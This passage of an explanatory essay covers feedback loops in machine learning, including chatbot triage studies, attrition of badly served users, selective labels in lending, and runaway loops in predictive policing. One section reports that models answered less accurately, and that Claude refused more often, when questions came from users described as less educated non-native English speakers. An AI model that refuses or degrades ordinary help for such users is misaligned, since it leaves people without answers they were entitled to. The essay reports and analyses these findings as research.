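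Doctors deal with vague descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term *preformulation gap* for the distance between a patient's vague concern and a usable description of the problem. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared trainee doctors with language models on 60 difficult cases, using the same simulated patient. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer exchanges.

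The three models Bean and colleagues tested are now old, and tests of newer ones have produced conflicting results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by doctors. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including some involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Laypeople are probably more likely to recognise a stroke than ketoacidosis without help, so the tool may have failed where they most needed its advice.

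*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes much of that failure rate to the test, which made the tool choose a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two recent Gemini models, and all five handled ketoacidosis correctly every time. On an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 gave the right advice in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The Claude models were right every time in both formats. But the researchers couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health itself, and they used single messages written by language models in the style of patients. Their results show what newer models can do with a reasonably informative message, but responding to such messages was not the main difficulty in Bean's study.

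Bean and colleagues told people to use a chatbot, so their study can't show who chooses to use one. OpenAI's figures suggest that health questions are very common. Vague questions are far more common in real use than in medical licensing exams, which state the relevant symptoms. Real use therefore concentrates more than exams do on inputs that models handle worse. None of these studies shows that the people who describe their symptoms worst ask chatbots more often than other people do.

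### Users whom models serve worse

A model's accuracy can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small model Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of invented users. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. The differences were smaller on school science questions, and for GPT-4 they were not significant. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

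Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect. Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, although a chatbot that stores facts about its users could have similar information. Newer models have replaced all three, so the sizes of these gaps date from 2024. The study measured only error, not how much each group used the models. Daepp and Slaughter cite several surveys in which more educated people were more likely to adopt AI, so the people the models served worse were also less likely to be using them.

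The pattern is similar across languages. Daepp and Slaughter compared use of Copilot in each language with how well 15 language models performed in it on a standard test. The average score was 65 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58 for those of Asia and Oceania and 41 for those of Africa. Languages that scored below about 65 generally had less than a hundredth as much use as English, and African languages were almost absent. In Africa and Asia, English made up a larger share of use than the number of English speakers would suggest. People may be switching to a language that works better, although the data can't prove it. Those who switch then write as non-native speakers, which may be another weak area for models. Daepp and Slaughter note that models have improved across languages since 2024.

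Some people don't use AI at all. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has very little text online, compared with 21.3% in other countries, according to *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025). After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues estimated that language reduced use by about 2 percentage points, or a fifth of its level in those countries. The estimate is uncertain, since two of their four statistical methods gave ranges that just included zero.

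*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) looks only at people with internet access. In 15 economies where few people are online, 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. Much of the raw gap between countries therefore reflects a lack of internet access rather than dissatisfaction with the models.

Whether badly served people are overrepresented among a model's users depends on whether the users are compared with the test data or the population. Suppose a model gets 15% of answers wrong for a badly served group and 5% wrong for everyone else. The group makes up 1% of the test data, 10% of users and 20% of the population. The error rate is then 5.1% in testing, 6% in use and 7% if everyone used the model equally. The group's share of users is smaller than its share of the population but larger than its share of the test data. A developer who had tested only on fluent English would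 therefore find more errors in use than expected, even though many of the people the model served worst had stayed away.

### When badly served users leave

People can leave a service only over errors they notice. Someone dictating a message can see that the transcript is wrong and type instead, whereas most of Bean's participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. When people can see the errors, the third premise fails, and they may use the model less where it is weak.

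Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed the process behind the earlier voice-assistant example, in which a company retrains its model on the users who remain. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ the group's average loss (here, its error rate), and $b_k$ the number of newcomers per round. If $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of users who stay, then

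$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

In the simplest case, the fraction who leave equals the error rate, so $\nu(R_k) = 1 - R_k$. The group's size is steady when the number leaving, $\lambda_k R_k$, equals the number arriving, $b_k$. Its size is then $b_k / R_k$, so a group with three times the error rate ends up a third as large.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the model's error rate is 10% for one group and 30% for the other. The groups settle at 10,000 and 3,333 users. The company then retrains the model to minimise the average error of its current users. Say the best available change reduces the first group's error rate to 4% but raises the second's to 40%. This lowers the average because the first group is three times as large. The groups then move towards 25,000 and 2,500 users.

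| Stage | Error, first group | Error, second group | Second group's share of users | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After users come and go | 10% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Just after retraining | 4% | 40% | 25% | 13% |
| After users come and go again | 4% | 40% | 9% | 7.3% |

The average error rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, but the second group's error rate has risen by a third. Newcomers still come equally from both groups, and their average error rate is now 22%, up from 20% at launch.

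The groups can start out equal. In another of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the model outputs a single number, which one group wants to be −1 and the other wants to be 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number they want, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stay. With equal groups of size $\lambda$, the best output is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and about 37% stay each round.

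Now suppose that by chance one group has $\varepsilon$ more users and the other $\varepsilon$ fewer. Retraining moves the output by $\varepsilon/\lambda$ towards the larger group. Its loss falls to about $1 - 2\varepsilon/\lambda$, so more of its members stay, and its surplus in the next round is

$$e^{-1}(\lambda + \varepsilon)\left(1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda}\right) - e^{-1}\lambda \approx \frac{3\varepsilon}{e} \approx 1.10\,\varepsilon.$$

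The surplus grows by about 10% a round, and eventually the model serves one group at the other's expense. If people left more readily, so that only a fraction $e^{-2 \times \text{loss}}$ stayed, the surplus would instead shrink to $5\varepsilon/e^2$, or about 0.68 of its size, each round. Most users would then be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers and restore the balance.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that was about equally accurate for two groups at the start. After 500 rounds of random fluctuations and retraining, almost all of its data came from one group. Fairness rules don't necessarily prevent this. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that equalising a quantity between groups can make the imbalance worse if that quantity isn't what makes people leave.

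The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of African-American and standard American English, then asked whether they would keep using the system. Among those assigned tweets in the minority dialect, about 70% said they would when the system had ordinary training, compared with 85% when its training gave more weight to badly predicted text. But the workers only reported what they would do, and they weren't necessarily writing in their own dialect, because the researchers assigned the tweets. The researchers calculated the long-run effects by putting these answers into the equations.

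Data from real services don't settle whether the loop is operating. If the loop were driving the language gap in AI use, that gap should widen. Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025, though one year is a short test. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate than newer users, and differences in task and country did not explain this. The company suggests that people improve with practice or that early adopters were more skilled to begin with. The exit dynamic would produce the same pattern, because many people who got poor results would have left before their sixth month.

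## Outcomes seen only where the model acted, and the runaway loop

When badly served users leave a voice assistant, its developers lose the recordings they would need to serve those users better. Other organisations limit their own data more directly, because they see outcomes only for the cases they choose to act on. A lender, for example, finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this *partial feedback* or *selective labels*.

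The second name comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether they would return for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces an older, medical version of the problem to work from 1983 on *verification bias*, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

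### Mistaken rejections last longer than mistaken approvals

Suppose a lender approves every type of applicant that its model expects to repay at least 90% of the time. If the model estimates 95% for a type whose true rate is 85%, the lender approves these applicants, loses money, retrains the model on the results and stops lending to them. If the model estimates 85% for a type whose true rate is 95%, the lender rejects these applicants and never collects the repayment data that retraining would need to correct the estimate. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) calls such false rejections self-reinforcing.

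A trial period in which the lender approves everyone reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose one type of borrower earns the lender an average of 0.2 units per loan, with a standard deviation of 1. The average return on 25 trial loans then has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it has a 16% chance of being negative. If it is, the lender stops lending to these borrowers and gives up an average of 0.2 units on each one who applies later. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved a general version of this in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. If such a type shares no features with other applicants and its true value is close enough to the cut-off, the expected loss of a learner that retrains only on approved cases grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

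Retraining can make a harmless model very wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. A single feature $x$ is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model has one adjustable number $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum, and predicts repayment with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The lender approves applicants for whom $\theta x$ is at least 0.

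With data on all applicants, the best $\theta$ is 0, and the lender approves everyone. But if $\theta$ starts even slightly above 0, the lender approves only the +1 group and sees all of them repay. Retraining on those loans pushes $\theta$ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would have repaid.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

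Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this works only if every kind of case had some chance of entering the sample. If the lender always rejects a type of applicant, there are no loans of that type to reweight, and adding more approved loans to the sample provides no direct evidence about that type.

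Lenders rarely find out how much this matters, because they would have to lend to people they expect to default. The online lender Monedo did so for a small random sample. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes an early version of the data, with 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones and almost 2,000 loans that Monedo granted without scoring. It reports a default rate 1.7 times as high among the unscored loans as among the accepted ones.

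*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used Monedo's random loans to check how well a lender can judge its own model. One of its four measures was the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Estimates from accepted loans alone typically missed the true AUC by about 0.12, a large error for models whose true AUC was about 0.8. Reweighting the accepted loans didn't help on this measure, with an error of 0.13, but it helped slightly on two of the other three. In simulations, the problem was worse when the lender accepted fewer applicants.

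Reweighting also fails when the people making decisions know something that the data leave out. Suppose that among defendants with identical files, half have a 10% risk of missing their court date and half have a 30% risk, and judges can tell them apart in the courtroom. If judges release only the first half, the risk estimated from the records is 10% for everyone with such a file, but releasing them all would produce a 20% rate of missed court dates. Another decade of these records would only make the 10% estimate more precise. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can generally only bound an algorithm's performance in this situation, unless it assumes that the recorded information explains the judges' choices.

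The problem persists. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the core difficulty is that a new system must be evaluated on data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve.

### Two areas, one officer and an urn

Police patrols also produce partial feedback, since officers see crimes only where they go. A crime forecast adds a second problem if it counts recorded crimes without adjusting for how often police were there to record them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem with a *Pólya urn*, a container of coloured balls whose contents change with each draw. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease, according to *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010).

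In the policing version, a city has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each ball in the urn represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer is sent to A.

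Ensign and colleagues call policing effective if each area's share of patrols equals its share of crime. They first assume that a patrolling officer finds crimes at the area's true rate, that nobody else reports any, and that patrols don't affect crime. The model's only new data are then *discovered incidents*, which police record because they were present.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose an officer has the same chance of finding a crime in either area. Nothing changes on days when the officer finds no crime, so only the days that add a ball matter. The probability that the added ball is red equals the current share of red balls.

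Let the urn start with $a$ red and $b$ black balls. The probability of one particular sequence of $m$ additions, $k$ of them red, is

$$\frac{a(a+1)\cdots(a+k-1)\;\times\; b(b+1)\cdots(b+m-k-1)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)\cdots(a+b+m-1)}.$$

The order of the colours doesn't appear in this formula. Starting from one ball of each colour, for example, red-red-black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black-red-red has 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The formula also equals

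$$\int_0^1 x^k(1-x)^{m-k} f(x)\,dx, \qquad f(x) \propto x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1},$$

where $f$ is the density of the *beta distribution* with parameters $a$ and $b$. The integral describes a different procedure with the same probabilities: pick a number $x$ once from the beta distribution, then make every new ball red with probability $x$, independently of the others. In that procedure the long-run share of red balls is plainly $x$. The urn's long-run share must therefore also be a random draw from the beta distribution, which depends only on the starting counts.

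With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so the officer is as likely to end up spending 5% of days in A as 50%. With large starting counts, the long-run split varies little, but it keeps whatever imbalance was in the old records. If the urn starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, the long-run share of red has a mean of 61.6% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. No amount of patrolling would bring the estimate to 50%, even though the two areas have the same crime rate.

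### Rates of 10% and 11%

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. Let $x$ be the share of red balls, $n$ the number of balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the two rates. The urn gains a red ball with probability $x\lambda_A$, which raises the share by $(1-x)/(n+1)$. It gains a black ball with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B$, which lowers the share by $x/(n+1)$. The expected change in a day is

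$$\frac{x\lambda_A(1-x) - (1-x)\lambda_B\,x}{n+1} = \frac{x(1-x)(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)}{n+1}.$$

This has the same sign everywhere between 0 and 1, and here it is negative because B has more crime. Renlund proved that the share in such an urn settles at a value where the expected change is zero, which here means 0 or 1. A share of 1 is unstable, since a share slightly below it tends to fall further. So the share of red balls goes to 0, and all patrols end up in B, although B has only 52.4% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues call this a "go with the winner" problem. It is a *runaway feedback loop*, in which acting on an estimate produces data that push the estimate further from the truth.

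The proof describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. Ignoring chance, each area's count grows at a percentage rate proportional to its crime rate, so B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, B's share takes about 37 years of daily patrols to rise from 50% to 60%, and almost nine billion years to reach 90%. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, it would reach 90% in about 13 years. When areas have similar crime rates, the starting counts and early luck therefore matter much more than the runaway loop over any realistic period.

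The loop runs faster if old records expire, as they do in software that uses only recent months of data. The urn then stays small, so each new ball changes the shares more. An area can also lose its last ball, after which the officer never goes there again.

The urn goes wrong because it compares counts. If the police instead divided the crimes found in each area by the number of days they patrolled it, they would get estimates close to 10% and 11%, however unevenly they had split their time. They would still need to keep visiting both areas.

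### Adding residents' reports

Police also record *reported incidents*, crimes that residents tell them about, and these arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Let $w_d$ and $w_r$ be the weights that the model gives to discovered and reported incidents, with $w_d + w_r = 1$. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rates at which a patrol discovers incidents in each area, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which residents report them. The expected additions per day are

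$$\text{red: } w_d d_A x + w_r r_A, \qquad \text{black: } w_d d_B(1-x) + w_r r_B.$$

The share of red balls stops drifting when red makes up the same share of new balls as of existing ones. Setting the red additions equal to $x$ times all additions gives

$$w_d(d_B-d_A)x^2 + \big(w_d(d_A-d_B) - w_r(r_A+r_B)\big)x + w_r r_A = 0.$$

To put numbers into this, Ensign and colleagues took estimates of daily drug-use incidents from Lum and Isaac's 2016 study of Oakland, California. The region with the most police records, which they call Top1, had a rate of 3.69, and the runner-up, Top2, had 2.82. Top1 should therefore get 3.69/6.51 = 56.7% of patrols. With equal weights and accurate reporting, multiplying the equation by −2 gives

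$$0.87x^2 + 5.64x - 3.69 = 0, \qquad x = \frac{-5.64 + \sqrt{44.65}}{1.74} \approx 0.599.$$

(The other root is negative. The general solution that Ensign and colleagues print takes that root, which is right only when B is the area with more crime.)

Top1 thus gets 59.9% of patrols, an excess of about three percentage points but far below the 100% it would get from discovered incidents alone. The weights determine how close the loop comes to total runaway. The table also includes a third Oakland region, chosen at random, with a rate of 2.36.

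| Weight on discovered incidents | Top1's share against Top2 | Top1's share against the random region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 0.99 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents total runaway, because reports from the unpatrolled area keep adding balls to the urn. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, equal weights give B 53.6% of patrols, when the correct share is 52.4%.

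These figures all assume that residents of both areas report the same proportion of crimes. If people in Top1 reported half as often as people in Top2, Top1 would get 44.1% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. A model that used only the reports would give it 39.5%. Discovered incidents can therefore partly correct for biased reports, even though they also create the feedback.

### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

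Ensign and colleagues propose a repair that filters the data and leaves the forecasting model unchanged. When the officer discovers a crime, the police draw a second ball. They record the crime only if that ball is the other colour. An area that gets 90% of patrols thus has 90% of its discovered incidents discarded, and an area that gets 10% has 10% discarded.

Over 1,000 days, with a crime rate of 10% in both areas, this gives the following:

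| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of them kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes recorded | 9 | 9 |

The urn gains a red ball with probability $x \times \lambda_A \times (1-x)$ and a black ball with probability $(1-x) \times \lambda_B \times x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ however patrols are currently divided. The share of red balls then moves towards the correct share, $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. *Inverse-probability weighting* has the same effect without discarding any records. It weights each record in inverse proportion to the chance that police were there to make it.

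Filtering discards 82 of the 100 discovered crimes in the table, so the estimates will be noisy and slow to change. It also works only if both areas have some chance of being patrolled. If the share of red balls has already reached 0 or 1, there are no records from the other area to keep.

Reported incidents don't depend on patrols, so they need no filtering. Ensign and colleagues still adjust them, giving full weight to reports from whichever area the officer did not visit. By the algebra above, this adjustment is unnecessary if the police filter the discovered incidents with a second draw. Additions of each colour are then proportional to the crime rate of the area it represents, multiplied by $w_d x(1-x) + w_r$, which is the same for both areas.

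### Simulations with Oakland data

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with the Oakland rates, using past incident counts as the starting balls: 609 for Top1, 379 for Top2 and 7 for the random region. After every round, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing. They ran each version 1,000 times and looked at the first 1,000 days.

With discovered incidents only, the urn converged on sending every patrol to Top1, whichever region they paired it with. They report similar results when balls never expired, though the expected path suggests that this version is much slower. Against Top2, Top1's share after 1,000 days reaches about 70% without expiry and more than 90% with it. When discovered and reported incidents counted equally, the urn settled closer to the correct shares but still missed them. With the repair, it appeared to converge on the correct shares in both cases.

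They then simulated PredPol, commercial forecasting software that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used. PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each crime temporarily raises the chance of more crime nearby. It estimates the crime rate in region $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \theta\omega \sum_{s} e^{-\omega(t-s)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the region's background rate, and the sum runs over the times $s$ of the region's past recorded incidents. Each incident immediately raises the estimated rate by $\theta\omega$. This increase decays exponentially at rate $\omega$ and adds $\theta$ expected incidents over all future time. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.5 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day, an incident initially raises the rate by 0.05 incidents per day, and the increase halves about every seven days.

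The equation has no term for how many police were in the region. An incident police recorded because they were already there raises the estimate as much as one they would have heard about anyway. PredPol therefore forecasts where police will record incidents, which can differ from where crime happens.

In the simulation, PredPol trained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the officer went to one of two regions with probability proportional to its predicted rate. Ensign and colleagues ran each version 300 times for a simulated year. When PredPol used only discovered incidents, its allocations varied widely between runs and didn't converge on the correct shares. It was still prone to runaway feedback when many reported incidents were added. With the repair, its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares but remained noisy. Because the simulated crimes came from fixed rates,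 the simulation tests how PredPol responds to its own data, not how well it predicts real crime.

### Patrols sent only to the top areas

In the urn model, the officer goes to each area in proportion to the estimates, so even the lower-ranked area gets some patrols. Ensign and colleagues say that in PredPol's normal use, officers go to the areas with the highest predictions. Concentrating patrols this way makes the loop more severe.

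Suppose the officer always goes to the area with more balls. If only discovered incidents add balls, whichever area starts ahead gets every patrol from the first day, even if it has less crime. Giving reports equal weight does not necessarily fix this. Each day the patrolled area gains its full crime rate in balls, half from discoveries and half from reports, while the other area gains only half of its rate. The leader therefore stays ahead even if the other area has almost twice as much crime.

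In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) compared two ways of dividing patrols. Its simulations used artificial data, and a police visit made police five times as likely to detect a crime. When two areas had equal crime and police divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, an initial split of 20% and 80% persisted, as the urn model predicts. When FRA replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, the second area had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. In ten runs that started from an even split, the classifier sent all patrols to the first area five times and to the second five times, though one run took more than 400 weeks to do so.

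FRA's second simulation had 25 areas and concentrated patrols on the five with the most predicted crime. Crime was equally common everywhere, but the old records showed more of it in five areas. After a year, the estimates for those five had risen further and the rest had fallen. Even when the starting records matched the true crime rates, the simulation exaggerated the differences between areas. FRA stresses that human officers would question such forecasts, but its simulations leave this out.

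### More than two areas

The runaway result also holds for more than two areas when only discovered incidents count. An area's expected share of balls grows if its crime rate is above the average rate across patrols, and shrinks if it is below. As patrols shift towards areas with more crime, that average rises, until only the area with the highest rate is still gaining.

The repair depends on the number of areas. With ten areas, each gets about a tenth of the patrols, so the second ball is usually a different colour and the police discard few records. If nine areas have a crime rate of 10% and one has 11%, the rule sends 17.4% of patrols to the last area, when the correct share is 10.9%. Making the probability of keeping a record strictly inversely proportional to its area's chance of a patrol would fix this. Ensign and colleagues expected their solution to extend to more areas but warned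 that the much smaller probabilities might cause difficulties.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated Baltimore's neighbourhoods using real crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 87.5%. Each extra officer therefore adds fewer records than the last, which should dampen the loop. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The researchers ran each setting 20 times over 300 days, comparing PredPol with two maps of past crime, one using the last month of records and the other a year.

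Patrols still became more concentrated over time. The amount of past data a map used seemed to matter, as it does in the urn. On both measures, inequality between neighbourhoods changed most slowly under the map with a year of records in six of the eight settings. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven settings, but by the last day the one-year map was ahead in six. In some settings the loop led to more patrols in White neighbourhoods than in Black ones, so its direction depends on the city's records and geography.

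### When patrols prevent crime

In the urn, as in the FRA and Baltimore simulations, crime happens at the same rate whether or not police are present. Deterrence would weaken the loop, because a heavily patrolled area would have fewer crimes to discover. Return to the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, and suppose that a constant patrol cuts an area's crime by a fifth, and a part-time patrol by proportionately less. If $y$ is B's share of patrols, the urn stops drifting when an officer would find crime equally often in both areas:

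$$11(1 - 0.2y) = 10\big(1 - 0.2(1-y)\big), \qquad y \approx 0.71.$$

B then gets 71% of patrols rather than all of them. Complete runaway occurs only if constant patrol cuts crime by less than an eleventh, or about 9%, because B must still have more crime under constant patrol than A has with none. Even with deterrence, the records are inaccurate because they mix differences in crime between A and B with the effects of policing.

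### When police do not find crimes at the true rate

Officers may also notice crime more easily in some places than others. If they notice 90% of the crimes they could find in A and 75% in B, the discovery rates are 9% and 8.25%, although B has more crime. If the model learns only from discovered incidents, all patrols end up in A. FRA's simulations produced the same reversal when crime was made easier to observe in the area that had less of it.

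Filtering can't correct this, because it removes only the effect of how often police visit an area. The remaining records still reflect what police notice there. In this example, 52.2% of patrols would go to A under the repaired urn, though A has 47.6% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may stop working if discovered and reported incidents don't track true crime rates, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime.

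## What studies of predictive policing have found

A runaway feedback loop in a real city would need forecasts that follow police records, officers who patrol the areas forecast to have crime, and patrols that add new records. Researchers have shown with real data that forecasts follow the records. They have mostly simulated the records that patrols add, because police forces have released very little data on where their officers went.

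### Drug crime in Oakland

To check whether police records are biased, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug use because Americans report it in a national health survey. They combined the 2011 survey with a simulated population that had Oakland's demographics, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. The estimates varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

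Lum and Isaac then applied PredPol's published algorithm to the city's records of drug crime to see which squares it would have marked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. The algorithm reproduced a pattern in old records, but this result doesn't show a feedback loop because no officers acted on the forecasts.

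Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes recorded in each square on the days when the algorithm targeted it, and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted squares and other squares grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

This loop is milder than the one in the urn model, where an area that gets no patrols produces no discovered incidents. In the Oakland simulation, squares without extra patrols keep all their original records, and a square targeted every day records 1.2 times its original number of crimes, however long the simulation runs. The 20% increase, which was assumed rather than measured, therefore limits how far the records can drift. An increase of that size is probably still large enough to matter. Semsar and colleagues describe a separate simulation by Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders,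 in which adding 10% more crimes to the records noticeably changed the forecasting model's parameters.

### Whether the Oakland result applies to burglary

PredPol's defenders objected that the company doesn't predict drug crime and that it uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could check police records of it against a survey, and they meant their argument to apply to any model that learns from uncorrected police records.

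Some police forces used PredPol's software to predict drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, obtained millions of the company's forecasts and found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. PredPol's chief executive said the company advised agencies against this but left the decision to them.

Another objection was that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at places such as parties and nightclubs. Because some of this use happens outside the home, the estimates could still put it in the wrong place, but the error would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests. The simulation with 20% more crimes doesn't depend on where drug users live.

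The reply is less convincing about the size of the loop for other crimes. Police discover many drug offences themselves, whereas victims usually report burglaries. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that attribute about 80% of crime reports to victims and witnesses and about 6% to police at the scene. If police discoveries make up 6% of new records in the urn model of Oakland's two busiest regions, and residents of both regions report crime equally often, the busier region's share of patrols settles at 57.1%, compared with a correct share of 56.7%.

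The feedback loop has little effect with that mix of incidents. It has a much larger effect if a police force feeds the model data on drug offences or the results of street searches, because nearly all of these are discovered incidents.

### Bias in victims' reports

Leaving out discovered crime removes most of the loop, but the remaining records can still be biased. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this in a simulation of Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

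Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey. They trained one version of a model similar to PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each version picked 50 hotspots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. The version trained on all crimes picked about the right number of hotspots in each district.

The model trained on reported crimes predicted only about a fifth as many hotspots in Usaquén as the district really had. Usaquén had the highest share of residents who had been victims, at 18%, but the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, the model predicted 26% too many hotspots. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hotspot. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar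 gaps, so they don't come from PredPol's formula.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for differences in crime reporting by dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hotspots, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in a district each have ten crimes, and victims happen to report four in the first and one in the second. Dividing both numbers by the same rate still makes the first square look four times as dangerous. A correction would need a reliable reporting rate for every square, which no survey provides.

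The bias did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the districts with too many predicted hotspots ranged from middle-class to poor.

In this simulation the bias doesn't grow, because patrols have no effect on crime or on reporting. Akpinar and colleagues suspect that real patrols affect both. They cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after the media publicised police violence against an unarmed Black man. If heavy policing discourages people from reporting, forecasts for the area will fall. This would be the opposite of the urn model's feedback loop, and would leave victims there with less protection.

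### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the only experiment on whether forecasts change whom police arrest. It used data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, the forecasting vendor, as the paper discloses.

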